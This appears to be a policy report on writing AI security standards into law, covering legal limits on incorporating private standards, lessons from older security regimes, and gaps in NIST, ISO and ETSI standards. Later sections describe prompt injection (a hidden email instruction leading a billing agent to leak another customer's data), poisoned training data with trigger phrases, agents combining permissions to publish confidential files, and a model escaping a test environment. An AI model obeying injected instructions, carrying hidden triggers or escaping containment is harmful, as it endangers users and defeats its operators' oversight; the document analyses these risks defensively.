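The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and courts are most suspicious when Congress passes that power to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later it accepted a revised scheme in which producers proposed prices and a federal commission made the final decision. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court similarly upheld the role of a private company that helps run a federal telephone subsidy, because the company works under a federal agency that makes the decisions.

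On that reasoning, a federal act ordering AI developers to follow ISO/IEC 27001 "as revised from time to time" would be open to challenge, because ISO is a private body and no US official would approve its revisions. The act would be much safer from challenge if an agency could reject a revision. NIST is part of the government, so the main problem with a dynamic reference to its standards is procedural. Agencies normally have to publish binding rules for comment and answer objections. NIST consults the public on its guidance but writes it outside that process.

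A federal statute can sometimes adopt another body's text along with any later changes to it. In *United States v. Sharpnack* (1958), the Supreme Court upheld an act that defines crimes on federal land by the current law of the surrounding state. State constitutions can be stricter, and many state courts have refused to let a state statute follow another body's future changes. A state AI security law would therefore be safer with a static reference or with a safe harbour, which companies can choose whether to use.

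Having an agency adopt the standard is the constitutionally safest arrangement, but Congress has to grant the power clearly. Since the Supreme Court decided *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. An agency that tried to impose AI security standards under a vague, decades-old statute would have to persuade a court that Congress had given it that power.

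Since *Meroni* (1958), the EU's highest court has barred EU institutions from giving outside bodies wide discretion. Harmonised standards are easier to defend under this rule because they are formally voluntary and the Commission checks them before they have legal effect, though in practice companies have strong reasons to follow them. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it, because of the legal effects that legislation gives it.

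### Paying to read the law

People ought to be able to read a standard that is part of the law, but many standards cost money. Standards bodies use the income to fund their work. NIST's publications are free, and works by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States. ISO sells ISO/IEC 27001 for more than 100 Swiss francs, and a company may also need several related documents.

US agencies must ensure that any standard they incorporate is "reasonably available", but that doesn't mean free to copy. The CMMC rule incorporates some ISO/IEC standards that may cost money. The Federal Register notice directs readers to an American National Standards Institute website where they can read incorporated standards for free, but they have to install a plug-in and accept a licence, and they cannot print or download the text. This is enough for checking one requirement, but poorly suited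 to running a compliance programme or writing a detailed criticism of a proposed rule.

Public.Resource.Org, a US non-profit that posts legal materials online, has fought much of the litigation over access. Several American standards bodies sued it for copyright infringement after it posted their standards. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in its favour, holding that non-commercial publication of standards that the law incorporates is fair use, an exception to copyright. The court did not hold that a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law. The Fifth Circuit, an appeals court covering Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had gone further in *Veeck v. Southern Building Code Congress International* (2002), holding that a private model building code enters the public domain as the law of the towns that adopt it.

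Readers have had less success in making agencies provide the text. In *Milice v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2021), a parent challenged a rule incorporating a revised safety standard for infant bath seats, which she could not read freely without paying. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., dismissed the case because she had filed it too late, without deciding the question of access. The case shows a weakness of the infant-product method, whose fast updates leave the public little time to find a revision, pay for it and object.

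The EU's highest court went further on access in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, decided on 5 March 2024. The two groups had asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing the standards bodies' commercial interests, and a lower court agreed. The highest court overturned both decisions. It held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, so citizens may need to read them to check what the law requires, and that this was an overriding public interest in disclosure.

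The ruling requires the Commission to release those standards on request. It did not abolish copyright in harmonised standards or order the standards bodies to publish everything online. It weakens the assumption that the EU can give a document legal effect and let its publisher decide who reads it. People could make the same kind of request for a future AI security standard supporting Article 15 once the Commission had cited it in the Official Journal.

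Standards bodies reply that free access could reduce the income that pays for revisions, and a standard that nobody can afford to revise would go out of date just as a static reference does. Bills in the US Congress known as the Pro Codes Act would let these bodies keep their copyright in standards incorporated into law if they made them free to read online. That would protect their sales, but researchers would still need permission or a fair-use defence to copy, annotate or compare the texts. A legislature could avoid the dispute by naming a NIST document, or by paying a standards body for the right to publish its text.

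## How have standards-based security rules fared in other industries?

Several American industries had security standards long before anyone proposed them for AI developers, so their rules have had time to age. RAND's study of frontier AI security compares some of these regimes. Mitch and colleagues chose regimes that apply mainly to private organisations in the United States, and looked for variety in who ran them, what they protected, how they set requirements and whether firms had to take part. They mention seven regimes in the text but list eight in their overview table: chemical plants, electricity, nuclear power, classified information, defence contractors, cloud services sold to the government, health records and payment cards.

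Every regime studied had four elements: a leading body with the authority, money and expertise to run it; written requirements for firms; audits or other checks on whether firms meet them; and possible consequences for firms that don't, such as a fine, a lost licence or bad publicity. Where one of these elements was weak, fewer firms complied and security gaps were more common. Three of the four depend on people doing their jobs year after year, rather than on what the rule says.

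RAND chose its cases for variety and did not pair technology-neutral rules with technology-specific ones, so the study cannot show which kind lasts longer. Some features of each regime may be political compromises that nobody would choose again. The researchers could not rank the approaches because there is little public data on firms' security, and this shortage also affects the evidence below.

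### Chemical plants

The chemical-plant standards come close to what supporters of technology-neutral rules would want. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) introduced them in 2007 for plants with dangerous quantities of chemicals such as chlorine, and by 2020 they covered about 3,300 plants. One of the 18 standards dealt with computers and required plants to "deter cyber sabotage", including by keeping unauthorised people out of the systems that control their physical processes. Each plant wrote its own security plan, and DHS inspectors visited before approving the plan and again later to check that the plant was following it.

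That duty would still make sense today, but DHS neglected the guidance on how to meet it. DHS published the guidance in May 2009 and wrote in it that periodic updates were likely. *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2020), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that DHS had not updated the guidance in more than a decade and had no process for keeping it current. In 2014, DHS had compared the guidance with NIST's new Cybersecurity Framework and found no significant gaps, but it noted some subjects worth considering, such as protecting removable media like USB sticks.

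This probably harmed some plants more than others. Of five industry associations that GAO interviewed, three called the guidance a helpful baseline. Two said it had become less relevant to their larger members, which had adopted newer standards, and one of those two thought smaller companies probably still found it useful. Mitch and colleagues describe this finding as some plants considering the standards themselves irrelevant, which goes further than what GAO heard. Because larger firms had newer standards, the plants most at risk may have been small ones that relied on the guidance and had no newer source of advice.

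Inspectors read policies, interviewed staff and toured control rooms. They never tried to break into a plant's network, because a test might have disrupted its operations. A plant could also refuse to demonstrate a security control if doing so would breach company policy. In 2019 the programme had 136 inspectors and two specialist cyber analysts.

Nobody knows how much the programme achieved. HSToday published a claim from the programme's side that the programme had improved security at high-risk plants by an average of nearly 60%. But GAO had found in 2018 that the programme's new performance measure did not capture how much its inspections reduced plants' vulnerability. When GAO later asked for the old data, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme within DHS, no longer kept them in a form GAO could readily review.

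The CFATS programme ended in July 2023 because the last of its temporary authorisations from Congress expired, not because its guidance was outdated. The House voted 409–1 for a two-year extension, but the bill stalled in the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023). Dark Reading's *CISA to Congress* reports that officials had been planning a new rule to strengthen the physical and cyber requirements when their authority lapsed.

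GAO's *Chemical Security* reported in September 2026 that CISA can no longer collect the information it needs to identify high-risk plants. It also cannot require those plants to assess their security or penalise them for weaknesses. CISA has not studied how the lapse affected security. The number of active staff supporting its chemical work fell from 214 in fiscal year 2024 to 52 in fiscal year 2025. The programme had also been checking about 500,000 people against the government's terrorist watchlist, which plants cannot do themselves. Companies and officials called the loss of those checks the most serious consequence.

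Ojanen sees sunset clauses as a way to involve parliaments again, but here the programme expired even though almost every voting member of the House wanted to keep it, and Congress has not replaced it.

### Health records

The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic health records, has no expiry date and has changed little. The US Department of Health and Human Services published it in 2003 and last revised it in 2013, according to McCarter & English's *Proposed HIPAA Security Rule Amendments*.

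The HIPAA Security Rule leaves many choices open. Some of its measures are "required" and others are "addressable". A clinic or insurer must consider each addressable measure and, if it finds the measure unreasonable in its circumstances, record why and use an equivalent where that is reasonable. Encryption of stored records is addressable, which spared small practices a costly project in 2003. Encryption now comes built into ordinary laptops and phones, but the rule still lets an organisation explain why it doesn't use it.

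The open wording has also hurt HHS in court. The department fined the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4.3 million after an unencrypted laptop and two unencrypted USB drives holding patient data were lost or stolen. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the penalty, partly because the rule called for "a mechanism" for encryption, which the hospital had, and did not require that mechanism to cover every device.

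HHS proposed a stricter rule in January 2025. Its *HIPAA Security Rule NPRM* lists court decisions and failings that investigators kept finding among the reasons for the change. The proposal would end the distinction between required and addressable measures and make nearly all of them compulsory, according to Medical Economics' *HHS proposes rule to strengthen cybersecurity in U.S. health care sector*. Encryption and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, would become mandatory with few exceptions. Organisations would have to scan for vulnerabilities every six months and hire or assign someone to attempt a break-in every year.

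Healthcare Law Insights (2025) reports that breaches affecting at least 500 people rose 102% between 2018 and 2023, and that the 2023 breaches affected 167 million people. It is hard to tell how much the rule is to blame, because attackers also became more active in those years.

The stricter rule is still a proposal. McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has postponed the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027 and reclassified the rule as a "long-term action". Davis Wright Tremaine, in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), takes the new date as a sign that HHS has not given up on the rule. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) notes that an earlier update took from July 2010 to January 2013 under a single president, while this one has already passed from one administration to another. If HHS meets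 its new date, more than fourteen years will have passed between revisions.

HHS also lacks the staff to enforce its existing rule. Its Office for Civil Rights oversees more than a million organisations. Mitch and colleagues report that the office lost 30% of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023 while complaints and breaches increased, and that at one point it had 60 investigators. Its budget stayed at around $38 million a year from 2018 to 2020, according to Healthcare Dive. Axios' *HHS enforcement of health data privacy is lacking* (2024) quotes the office's director calling her requests for more money "unavailing".

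As of 2024, the Office for Civil Rights (OCR) had last audited organisations in 2016 and 2017. It examined 207 of them, or about one in 5,000, based on the figures in Foley & Lardner's *OCR Says HIPAA Audits Will Resume*. HHS's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), found in *The Office for Civil Rights Should Enhance Its HIPAA Audit Program* that the audits assessed only 8 of HIPAA's 180 requirements. None concerned technical safeguards, so an organisation could have passed without encrypting its laptops. OIG now records that OCR has widened its audits. But in July 2026 OIG closed, as unimplemented, its recommendation that OCR set standards for getting organisations to promptly correct the faults it finds.

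### Electricity and payment cards

In the electricity and payment-card industries, firms took the lead in writing the standards. Both industries have a weak-link problem, because one careless utility can destabilise the grid and one careless shop can expose card numbers that thieves use elsewhere.

In 1965, a power failure in Ontario cut off electricity to more than 30 million people in Canada and the north-eastern United States. The electricity industry responded by setting up the body now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to write voluntary reliability standards. An even larger blackout in 2003 helped persuade Congress to make the standards binding in 2005. NERC still writes them, including ten on protecting critical infrastructure, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them.

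Mitch and colleagues cite a 2019 GAO review which found that NERC's cybersecurity standards, though legally binding, did not fully cover the practices recommended by a leading standards organisation. They suggest that an industry may write less stringent rules for itself than a government would. FERC cannot write a standard on its own, but it can order NERC to fill a gap. In January 2023 it told NERC to require monitoring inside utilities' most important networks, to catch intruders who had already got past the outer defences. It approved the resulting standard in mid-2025. The process took about two and a half years, as long as the 2013 HIPAA update, but Congress did not have to act.

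After widespread fraud, payment-card companies wrote the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004, which binds merchants and payment processors through their contracts. Its 12 requirements are among the most prescriptive that RAND studied, with detailed rules on network access, mapping where card data travels, and testing. Mitch and colleagues think such detailed rules work because the firms they cover handle similar data in similar ways.

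Detailed standards need frequent revision, and PCI DSS has been revised often. It used to name SSL, a protocol for protecting web connections, as an example of strong encryption. Researchers published a serious flaw in SSL in October 2014, and by April 2015 the industry had revised the standard so that SSL no longer qualified. The case resembles the invented card-payment rule in the opening section, but the PCI DSS text was wrong for only about six months. Changing what merchants did took much longer, since the industry gave them until mid-2018 to stop using SSL.

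A standard that is kept up to date can still give false assurance. Outside companies scan merchants' systems to check compliance with PCI DSS. Mitch and colleagues cite a study in which some scanning tools did not consistently detect known vulnerabilities, so merchants with serious weaknesses sometimes received certificates. Merchants usually hire their own scanning company and have little reason to choose a stricter one.

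### The FTC's Safeguards Rule

The Safeguards Rule, which RAND did not study, is the clearest example of a rule that began as a general security duty and later added specific controls. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies it to financial businesses other than banks, including mortgage brokers, tax preparers and car dealers that arrange loans.

The 2002 version of the FTC's Safeguards Rule required each firm to have a written security programme suited to its size, its activities and the sensitivity of its customers' information. The firm had to put someone in charge, assess its risks, choose safeguards, supervise its suppliers, and adjust the programme as circumstances changed, but the rule did not name any technical safeguards.

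In October 2021 the FTC voted 3–2 to add specific requirements to its Safeguards Rule for non-bank financial firms. Firms must now encrypt customer information, use multi-factor authentication, restrict and log access, and dispose of data they no longer need. They must also either monitor their systems continuously or run yearly penetration tests and twice-yearly vulnerability scans. Firms with information on fewer than 5,000 consumers are exempt from some of these duties. Most of the new requirements were postponed until June 2023. The two dissenting commissioners valued the old rule's flexibility and feared that firms would spend money on a checklist instead of on their most serious risks.

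The new list consists of practices rather than specific products. The rule describes multi-factor authentication as proof of at least two of something the user knows, something the user has, and something the user is, so a login method invented after 2021 can qualify without an amendment. The person in charge of a firm's security can also approve an equivalent control in writing. The FTC made the duty much more specific while adding little that is likely to become outdated soon.

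### Do general rules become more specific?

Most of these regimes have moved towards specific, binding controls, though some have not completed the change and one has moved partly the other way.

| Regime | Early form | Later change | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plants | Results to achieve, with the means left open | Planned rule to strengthen cyber requirements | Abandoned when authority lapsed |
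| Health records | Required measures mixed with addressable ones | Proposal to make nearly all measures compulsory | Due in July 2027 at the earliest |
| Electricity | Voluntary standards | Binding standards, with new controls added since | In force |
| Payment cards | Detailed requirements | Option to design one's own controls, added in 2022 | In force |
| Non-bank financial firms | General duty to have a security programme | List of named controls | In force |

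The payment-card standard has long let firms use alternatives to its prescribed controls if they can show that these meet the same security objective, and its 2022 edition gave firms more freedom to design them. Five regimes are too few to establish a general trend, but these appear to have moved towards a mix of general goals and named controls rather than steadily from general rules to specific ones.

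The FTC and HHS turned to naming specific controls after years in which firms that were free to choose their own safeguards had often left out familiar ones. Encryption and code-based login checks, for example, were both available when the FTC wrote the first version of its rule in 2002. Frascella and Villegas Bravo (2023), in *Comments on Request for Information*, list controls on which they find near-consensus across security frameworks, including access controls, separation of systems, threat detection and incident response. They also cite a Department of Homeland Security estimate that 85% of data breaches were preventable. They wrote for two consumer and privacy groups that want stronger rules, and the estimate depends on what counts as preventable. Still, the history supports the EFF's premise that sound security practice changes slowly. It also suggests that a law requiring AI companies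 only to take reasonable care would eventually need a list of specific controls.

### Wording, upkeep and enforcement

Some of these failures came from loose wording, which was part of the reason HHS lost its penalty against MD Anderson. According to Mitch and colleagues, small health providers have struggled to complete the risk assessments that HIPAA requires because they lack the expertise and find the expectations complicated. A short list of compulsory measures might be easier for them to follow than a rule that lets them choose their own.

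More of the documented failures came from poor upkeep and weak enforcement. DHS did not update its chemical security guidance for a decade, Congress let the programme expire, HHS audited very few organisations, and some of the scanners used to check payment card security missed known flaws. Specific requirements were also broken when nobody checked compliance. The Pentagon's contract clause required an exact list of controls and let contractors vouch for their own compliance, but a 2019 audit found some without multi-factor authentication.

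The evidence is biased towards that conclusion, though, because GAO and inspectors general examine how agencies run their programmes and so mostly find management faults. Nobody has compared breach rates among similar firms under general and specific rules, which would be needed to measure the effect of wording alone.

An inspector can check a named control fairly quickly, but judging whether a plant has done enough to "deter cyber sabotage" takes expertise and time. The chemical programme had one inspector for about every 24 plants. The Office for Civil Rights, at its low point, had one investigator for about every 17,000 organisations, too few to review each one's reasons for skipping an addressable measure. Open-ended duties are therefore more practical in an industry with few firms, such as frontier AI, though the regulator still has to hire people who can assess what the developers tell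 it.

Having too few reviewers can also lead people to bypass a regime. The federal programme that approves cloud services has struggled to keep up with applications, and Mitch and colleagues report that some agencies responded by using unapproved services. If a law required AI developers to get a security plan approved before testing each model, similar delays would put pressure on officials to approve plans without proper review.

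Funding explains part of the difference between the regimes. Fees from the electricity and payment-card industries pay for most of the work on their security standards, which have been revised regularly. The chemical programme and HIPAA enforcement have relied on Congress for money, and the chemical programme also needed Congress to renew its legal authority. The charges on large frontier developers in New York's and Illinois's AI laws are a step towards the fee model. Fees would protect regulators' work from some budget cuts, but DHS had staff and money throughout the decade in which it failed to update its chemical guidance. A legislature that wants regular updates would also have to set a deadline for them.

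## What do existing security standards cover at an AI developer, and what do they miss?

A law that holds AI developers to a security standard protects the public only from the risks the standard covers. US lawmakers would most likely name general standards such as NIST's SP 800-53 and Cybersecurity Framework, or ISO/IEC 27001. These deal well with a frontier developer's more familiar risks, such as dishonest staff and careless suppliers. They offer much less protection against poisoned training data or instructions hidden in web pages that a model reads, and standards bodies are still writing several of the supplements that should fill those gaps.

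SP 800-53 contains more than a thousand controls and optional enhancements. NIST also publishes three baseline selections of these controls, for systems where a breach would have a low, moderate or high impact. The Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, from 2024, lists 106 outcomes, such as keeping stored data confidential. ISO/IEC 27001 requires an organisation to assess its risks, choose controls to treat them, compare its choice with the 93 controls listed in an annex, and justify leaving out any of those.

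In the table, "specific" means the standard names a suitable measure. "General" means it sets a broad goal, or names a measure that needs adapting. "None" means it has no control aimed at the risk.

| Risk | SP 800-53 | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 | ISO/IEC 27001 | What an AI developer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Specific for ordinary thieves | General | General | Protection against hostile states while the weights are in use |
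| Insiders | Specific | General | Specific | Scrutiny of investors and other influential outsiders |
| Software supply chain | Specific | General | General | Checks on ready-made models and data sets |
| Test environments | Specific, but partly outside the baselines | General | Specific on separating tests from live systems | Containment of a model that tries to get out |
| Poisoned training data | General | General | None | A way to find poison in authentic data |
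| Prompt injection | General | None | None | A reliable way to separate instructions from data |
| Agents with broad permissions | Specific on permissions | General | General | Limits on how agents combine their permissions |

A company may have to address a risk even when a standard has no specific requirement for it. ISO/IEC 27001 requires a certified organisation to treat the risks that its own assessment identifies, so a developer that lists prompt injection must address it. But the organisation decides which part of its business the certificate covers. An AI company could certify the systems behind its chatbot and leave out the research computers where it trains and tests new models.

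### Where the old controls fit, and where they stop

Model weights are files, and security staff have been protecting valuable files for decades. SP 800-53 has controls for encrypting stored data, restricting network traffic, checking employees' backgrounds, running an insider-threat programme and requiring two people to approve the most sensitive actions. Since 2020 it has also included a family of controls on suppliers, which matters to AI developers because they build on thousands of software packages that other people maintain.

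These supplier controls work less well for a ready-made model. A scanner can search a software package for known malicious code, but if an attacker has trained a model to misbehave when its input contains a certain phrase, the only trace is in the model's billions of parameters, which nobody can read like code. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, therefore requires companies to re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use. That is sensible, but an evaluation will reveal the hidden behaviour only if it happens to include the phrase.

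ISO/IEC 27001 and SP 800-53 both have controls that separate tests from live systems, mainly so that a faulty test doesn't damage the organisation's own operations or expose its data. But in the Hugging Face attack, the test damaged somebody else. SP 800-53 covers that risk in a control enhancement that requires an organisation to detect and block outgoing traffic that threatens external systems. Another control provides for "detonation chambers", isolated environments for opening suspicious files, which are designed for contents that may be hostile.

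NIST had published both controls by 2013, long before anyone needed to contain an AI agent, but neither is in any of its three baselines. Even a statute that required AI developers to meet the high baseline, the strictest of the three, would leave out two of the most relevant controls in the catalogue. Lawmakers who want to rely on established practice therefore have to specify which controls apply, as well as which document.

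Integrity checks confirm that nobody altered a file between its source and its destination, so they miss data that was poisoned at the source. If an attacker publishes several hundred web pages that teach a model to respond badly to a rare phrase, the developer downloads exactly what the attacker wrote and every check passes. ETSI's standard treats such poisoning as something developers will probably discover after training, if at all. It requires them to document where public training data came from and recommends recording each page's address and time of collection. If someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can use these records to check whether the model was trained on it, but the records do not keep poisoned data out.

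Prompt injection is an attack that gives an AI system instructions its operator did not intend, either directly or through material the system reads. SP 800-53 has an enhancement against injection attacks, but NIST wrote it with conventional software in mind. The usual remedy is to keep commands and data in separate channels. If someone types a database command into the "surname" box of a web form, the software stores it as text and never runs it. The control's goal still applies to language models, but this remedy is unavailable because a model receives its operator's instructions and the text of a web page as one stream of words.

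### Security levels and the controls without a standard

How much protection model weights need depends on who wants to steal them. An earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), sorted defences into five security levels by the type of attacker each level should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should usually stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals who attack opportunistically, with moderate effort |
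| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable states' hacking units |
| 5 | Those units' top-priority operations |

Mitch and colleagues use these levels in their proposals for regulating AI developers. In their scheme for companies that sell to the federal government, a model that handles personnel records would need protection up to level 3, one that handles law-enforcement data up to level 4, and one that handles secret intelligence up to level 5.

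They also compared the 126 measures the earlier report sets out for levels 2 to 4 with five existing documents: SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27002 (the guidance on ISO/IEC 27001's controls), a set of performance goals from the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, National Security Agency advice on deploying AI, and the payment-card standard. They list the most critical measures for which they found no detailed standard. The last column of this table is a judgement about whether each measure would make sense at a company that had nothing to do with AI.

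| Area | Measures without a detailed standard | Specific to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights | Monitoring every interaction with the weights; new hardware protections | Partly |
| Model resilience | Detecting and reconstructing suspicious outputs | Yes |
| Devices | Continuing checks for compromise on every device with access | No |
| Security tools | Convincing decoy systems; monitoring that most employees cannot reach | No |
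| Testing | Repeated attempts, automated and manual, to steal the weights | Only in what the testers try to steal |
| Organisation | Vetting investors; putting leak prevention above other goals; four independent layers of security | No |

About half of the missing measures are not specific to AI. Any company guarding a secret that a foreign government badly wanted would need decoys, hidden monitoring and investors it could trust. Much of the shortfall is therefore a gap between ordinary commercial security and security that can stop spies, and making a law specific to AI would not close it. The US programme for contractors that hold classified information already examines foreign ownership, so some of the missing measures have a model outside the general standards.

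"No detailed standard" also covers two different situations. Some of the ideas already appear in NIST's SP 800-53, which has a control on decoys and an enhancement that requires tests of whether information can be smuggled out. But neither is in the baselines, and the enhancement lets each organisation decide how often to test. For some other measures, nobody yet knows what good practice is. RAND's table is only a selection, with no total, so it cannot show what share of the 126 measures lacks a standard. The comparison stopped at level 4, so it left out the defences against states' most determined efforts.

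Existing standards do not cover limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold a model's weights, according to Mitch and colleagues. Such limits can slow theft because weights are very large. A hypothetical model with a trillion weights of two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in 200 seconds over a connection carrying ten gigabytes a second. If the hardware allowed only one megabyte a second to leave, the copy would take about 23 days, and security staff would have that long to notice. The limit would also slow legitimate work, so engineers need to learn how tight it can be. Mitch and colleagues suggest pilot programmes with interim guidelines until there is a consensus.

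Confidential computing is at a similar stage. It isolates data while a chip processes it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read it. Newer AI chips support this, but when RAND published its study in 2025, nobody had used it at the scale that frontier training requires. Anthropic had asked the US government for a technical standard for confidential computing.

RAND's proposed regime works around the missing standards by setting different types of requirement for different threats. For ordinary threats, it would prescribe controls drawn from NIST's AI security standards, once those exist. For hostile states, it would require a result, such as preventing them from reaching, copying or tampering with the weights, and let developers choose how to achieve it. A legislature can therefore act before the standards are ready. However, a regulator checking for that result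 has no agreed text to compare the developer's defences with, so it needs experts who can judge them directly.

### Base standards, profiles and overlays

Standards bodies usually supplement a general security standard for each technology instead of writing a complete new one. NIST uses two kinds of supplement. A community profile applies the Cybersecurity Framework to a group's shared interests, and NIST has made profiles for manufacturing, finance and telecommunications. A control overlay is more exact and adapts SP 800-53. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines overlays as fully specified sets of controls, enhancements and guidance that result from tailoring a baseline.

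A general control might require an organisation to log events but let it choose which ones. An overlay for AI agents could require it to log every command an agent runs, every credential it uses and every message it sends to another agent. The overlay could also add controls that the baseline omits, such as one on outgoing traffic that poses a threat.

This arrangement fits the EFF's argument because standards bodies can leave the slow-changing part alone and update a smaller document as the technology changes. A company that already follows SP 800-53 doesn't have to start again. The arrangement also shifts the risk of obsolescence to the supplement, which standards bodies have to write quickly and then revise, and their progress so far has been uneven.

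| Document | Purpose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-218A | Adds AI practices to NIST's framework for secure software development | Final since July 2024 |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | Applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI | Preliminary draft, with comments under review |
| NIST control overlays for AI | Adapt SP 800-53 to five uses of AI | A concept paper and one annotated outline |
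| ETSI EN 304 223 | Sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Final since December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | Supports the AI Act's security rule for high-risk systems | Draft; public enquiry closed in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Gives guidance on threats to AI systems | Published in October 2026 |

SP 800-218A is the most advanced of NIST's three supplements. It adds a practice for checking the integrity of training data before use, and tasks for protecting model weights from unauthorised access or change. NIST wrote it under an executive order from President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The guidance remains in place, and NIST plans to draw on it for the overlays.

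The Cyber AI Profile is broader. Its preliminary draft covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2026, held three online working sessions in April and May, and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The agency is still reviewing comments, according to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*. Megas, Patrick and Snyder (2026), *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1*, which NIST published in August, still lists the profile as a draft.

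The overlays are further behind. NIST had aimed to publish the first for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists only the concept paper of August 2025 and an outline from January 2026. The outline is for predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts demand. The other four planned overlays cover generative assistants, single agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The page lists no draft of the last three, which would bear most directly on incidents like those of 2026.

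ETSI's European standard has 13 principles, which run from design to disposal. It uses "shall" for mandatory provisions and "should" for recommendations. Operators of an AI system must log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends that they analyse the logs for security breaches. A company could follow every mandatory provision on logging and still not analyse its logs, the mistake that left most of the 2026 break-ins undetected for weeks or months.

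ETSI's provision on weights is equally mild. It requires developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where weights could be confidential. The standard does not cover academics who build systems purely for research and do not deploy them. That exclusion does not apply to OpenAI, but the standard's mandatory security testing applies to models that a developer releases, and the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. The standard is a useful baseline for companies that sell or use AI, but it would add little to what a frontier developer has already promised.

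CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft standard that supports Article 15 of the AI Act, covers only vulnerabilities, threats and risks specific to AI, and leaves the conventional security of computers and networks to other standards. It follows the Act's list of attacks and sets out how to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve each one, and how to limit the damage. It allows a justified alternative where a technique is not reasonably attainable, which should help it stay useful as technology changes.

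The draft also has the same gap as Article 15. It defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", which leaves out attacks that an AI system itself starts. Its definitions include direct and indirect prompt injection, but the clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, while data poisoning and model poisoning get more than two pages each.

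ISO/IEC 27090 offers guidance, so organizations can't be certified against it as they can against ISO/IEC 27001. ISO27001security, an independent site that comments on these standards, finds that ISO/IEC 27090 concentrates on deliberate, malicious attacks on AI systems by capable adversaries. It therefore seems to share the European draft's gap. Work on both documents began before the summer of 2026, and the next editions may show whether the break-ins changed the standards bodies' approach.

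### One control, from the catalogue to an agent

Nearly everyone agrees on least privilege, so it is a useful control to compare across these documents. SP 800-53 requires organisations to allow users, and processes acting on their behalf, only the access they need for their assigned tasks. An AI agent is a process acting on a user's behalf, so the control covers agents without amendment, although NIST wrote it for ordinary software. The moderate and high baselines include it, but the low baseline does not. The Cybersecurity Framework also names least privilege as part of managing permissions, and ISO/IEC 27001's annex requires organisations to restrict and manage privileged access.

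Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' emails about their bills. The agent has to read incoming mail, look up accounts and send replies. Following the principle of least privilege, the company doesn't let it change bills or see staff records. Then someone sends an email containing hidden text that instructs the agent to look up another customer's account and send the details to an outside address. If the agent does this, the data leak even though the company applied least privilege correctly, because the agent used only permissions it needs for its job.

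A human clerk with the same access would probably have ignored the hidden text, so the company never had to think about it. For the agent, the company can apply the same principle to each customer message instead of the whole job. It can give the agent access only to the account of the customer who wrote in, and let it reply only to that customer's registered address. The agent then could not carry out the hidden instruction. SP 800-53 permits this interpretation and may even imply it, but an auditor could also accept a looser one, in which "assigned tasks" means the whole job.

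Groups of agents make the problem harder. If one agent can read confidential files, another can reach the internet, and the two can exchange messages, as OpenAI's agents did in July, then together they can publish those files, though neither could alone. Reviewing each agent's account separately would not reveal this. SP 800-53 has a separate control on the flow of information between systems that could address it, if someone recognises that messages between agents count as such a flow.

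ETSI's standard applies the principle of least privilege to AI systems. It requires companies to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and to assess the risk of granting them. Developers must also apply least privilege in the separate environments where they develop and tune models. These rules don't specify how long an agent should keep a permission or what a group of agents may do together. Those details would belong in NIST's overlays for single and multiple agents.

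On 1 May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face attack, agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It strongly recommends that organisations align the risks of AI agents with their existing security model. National Law Review's *U.S. and Allies Release "Careful Adoption" Guidance for Agentic AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, interprets this to mean that existing security models provide a strong foundation. According to the summary, the guidance contains more than 100 recommended practices in 28 pages. Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes strict control of privileges, continuous monitoring, strong identity management and human oversight as necessary, all of which would be familiar to a security manager.

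The guidance supports the EFF's position up to a point. Six agencies with access to secret intelligence about real attacks chose to extend the existing security discipline rather than call for a new one. But *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, in a passage reproduced by a privacy forum, also tells organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The agencies would have had less reason to set these limits if existing security models were enough for any use of agents. CISA (2026) lists privilege escalation, emergent behaviours and accountability gaps among the new risks, and only the first has a long history in security.

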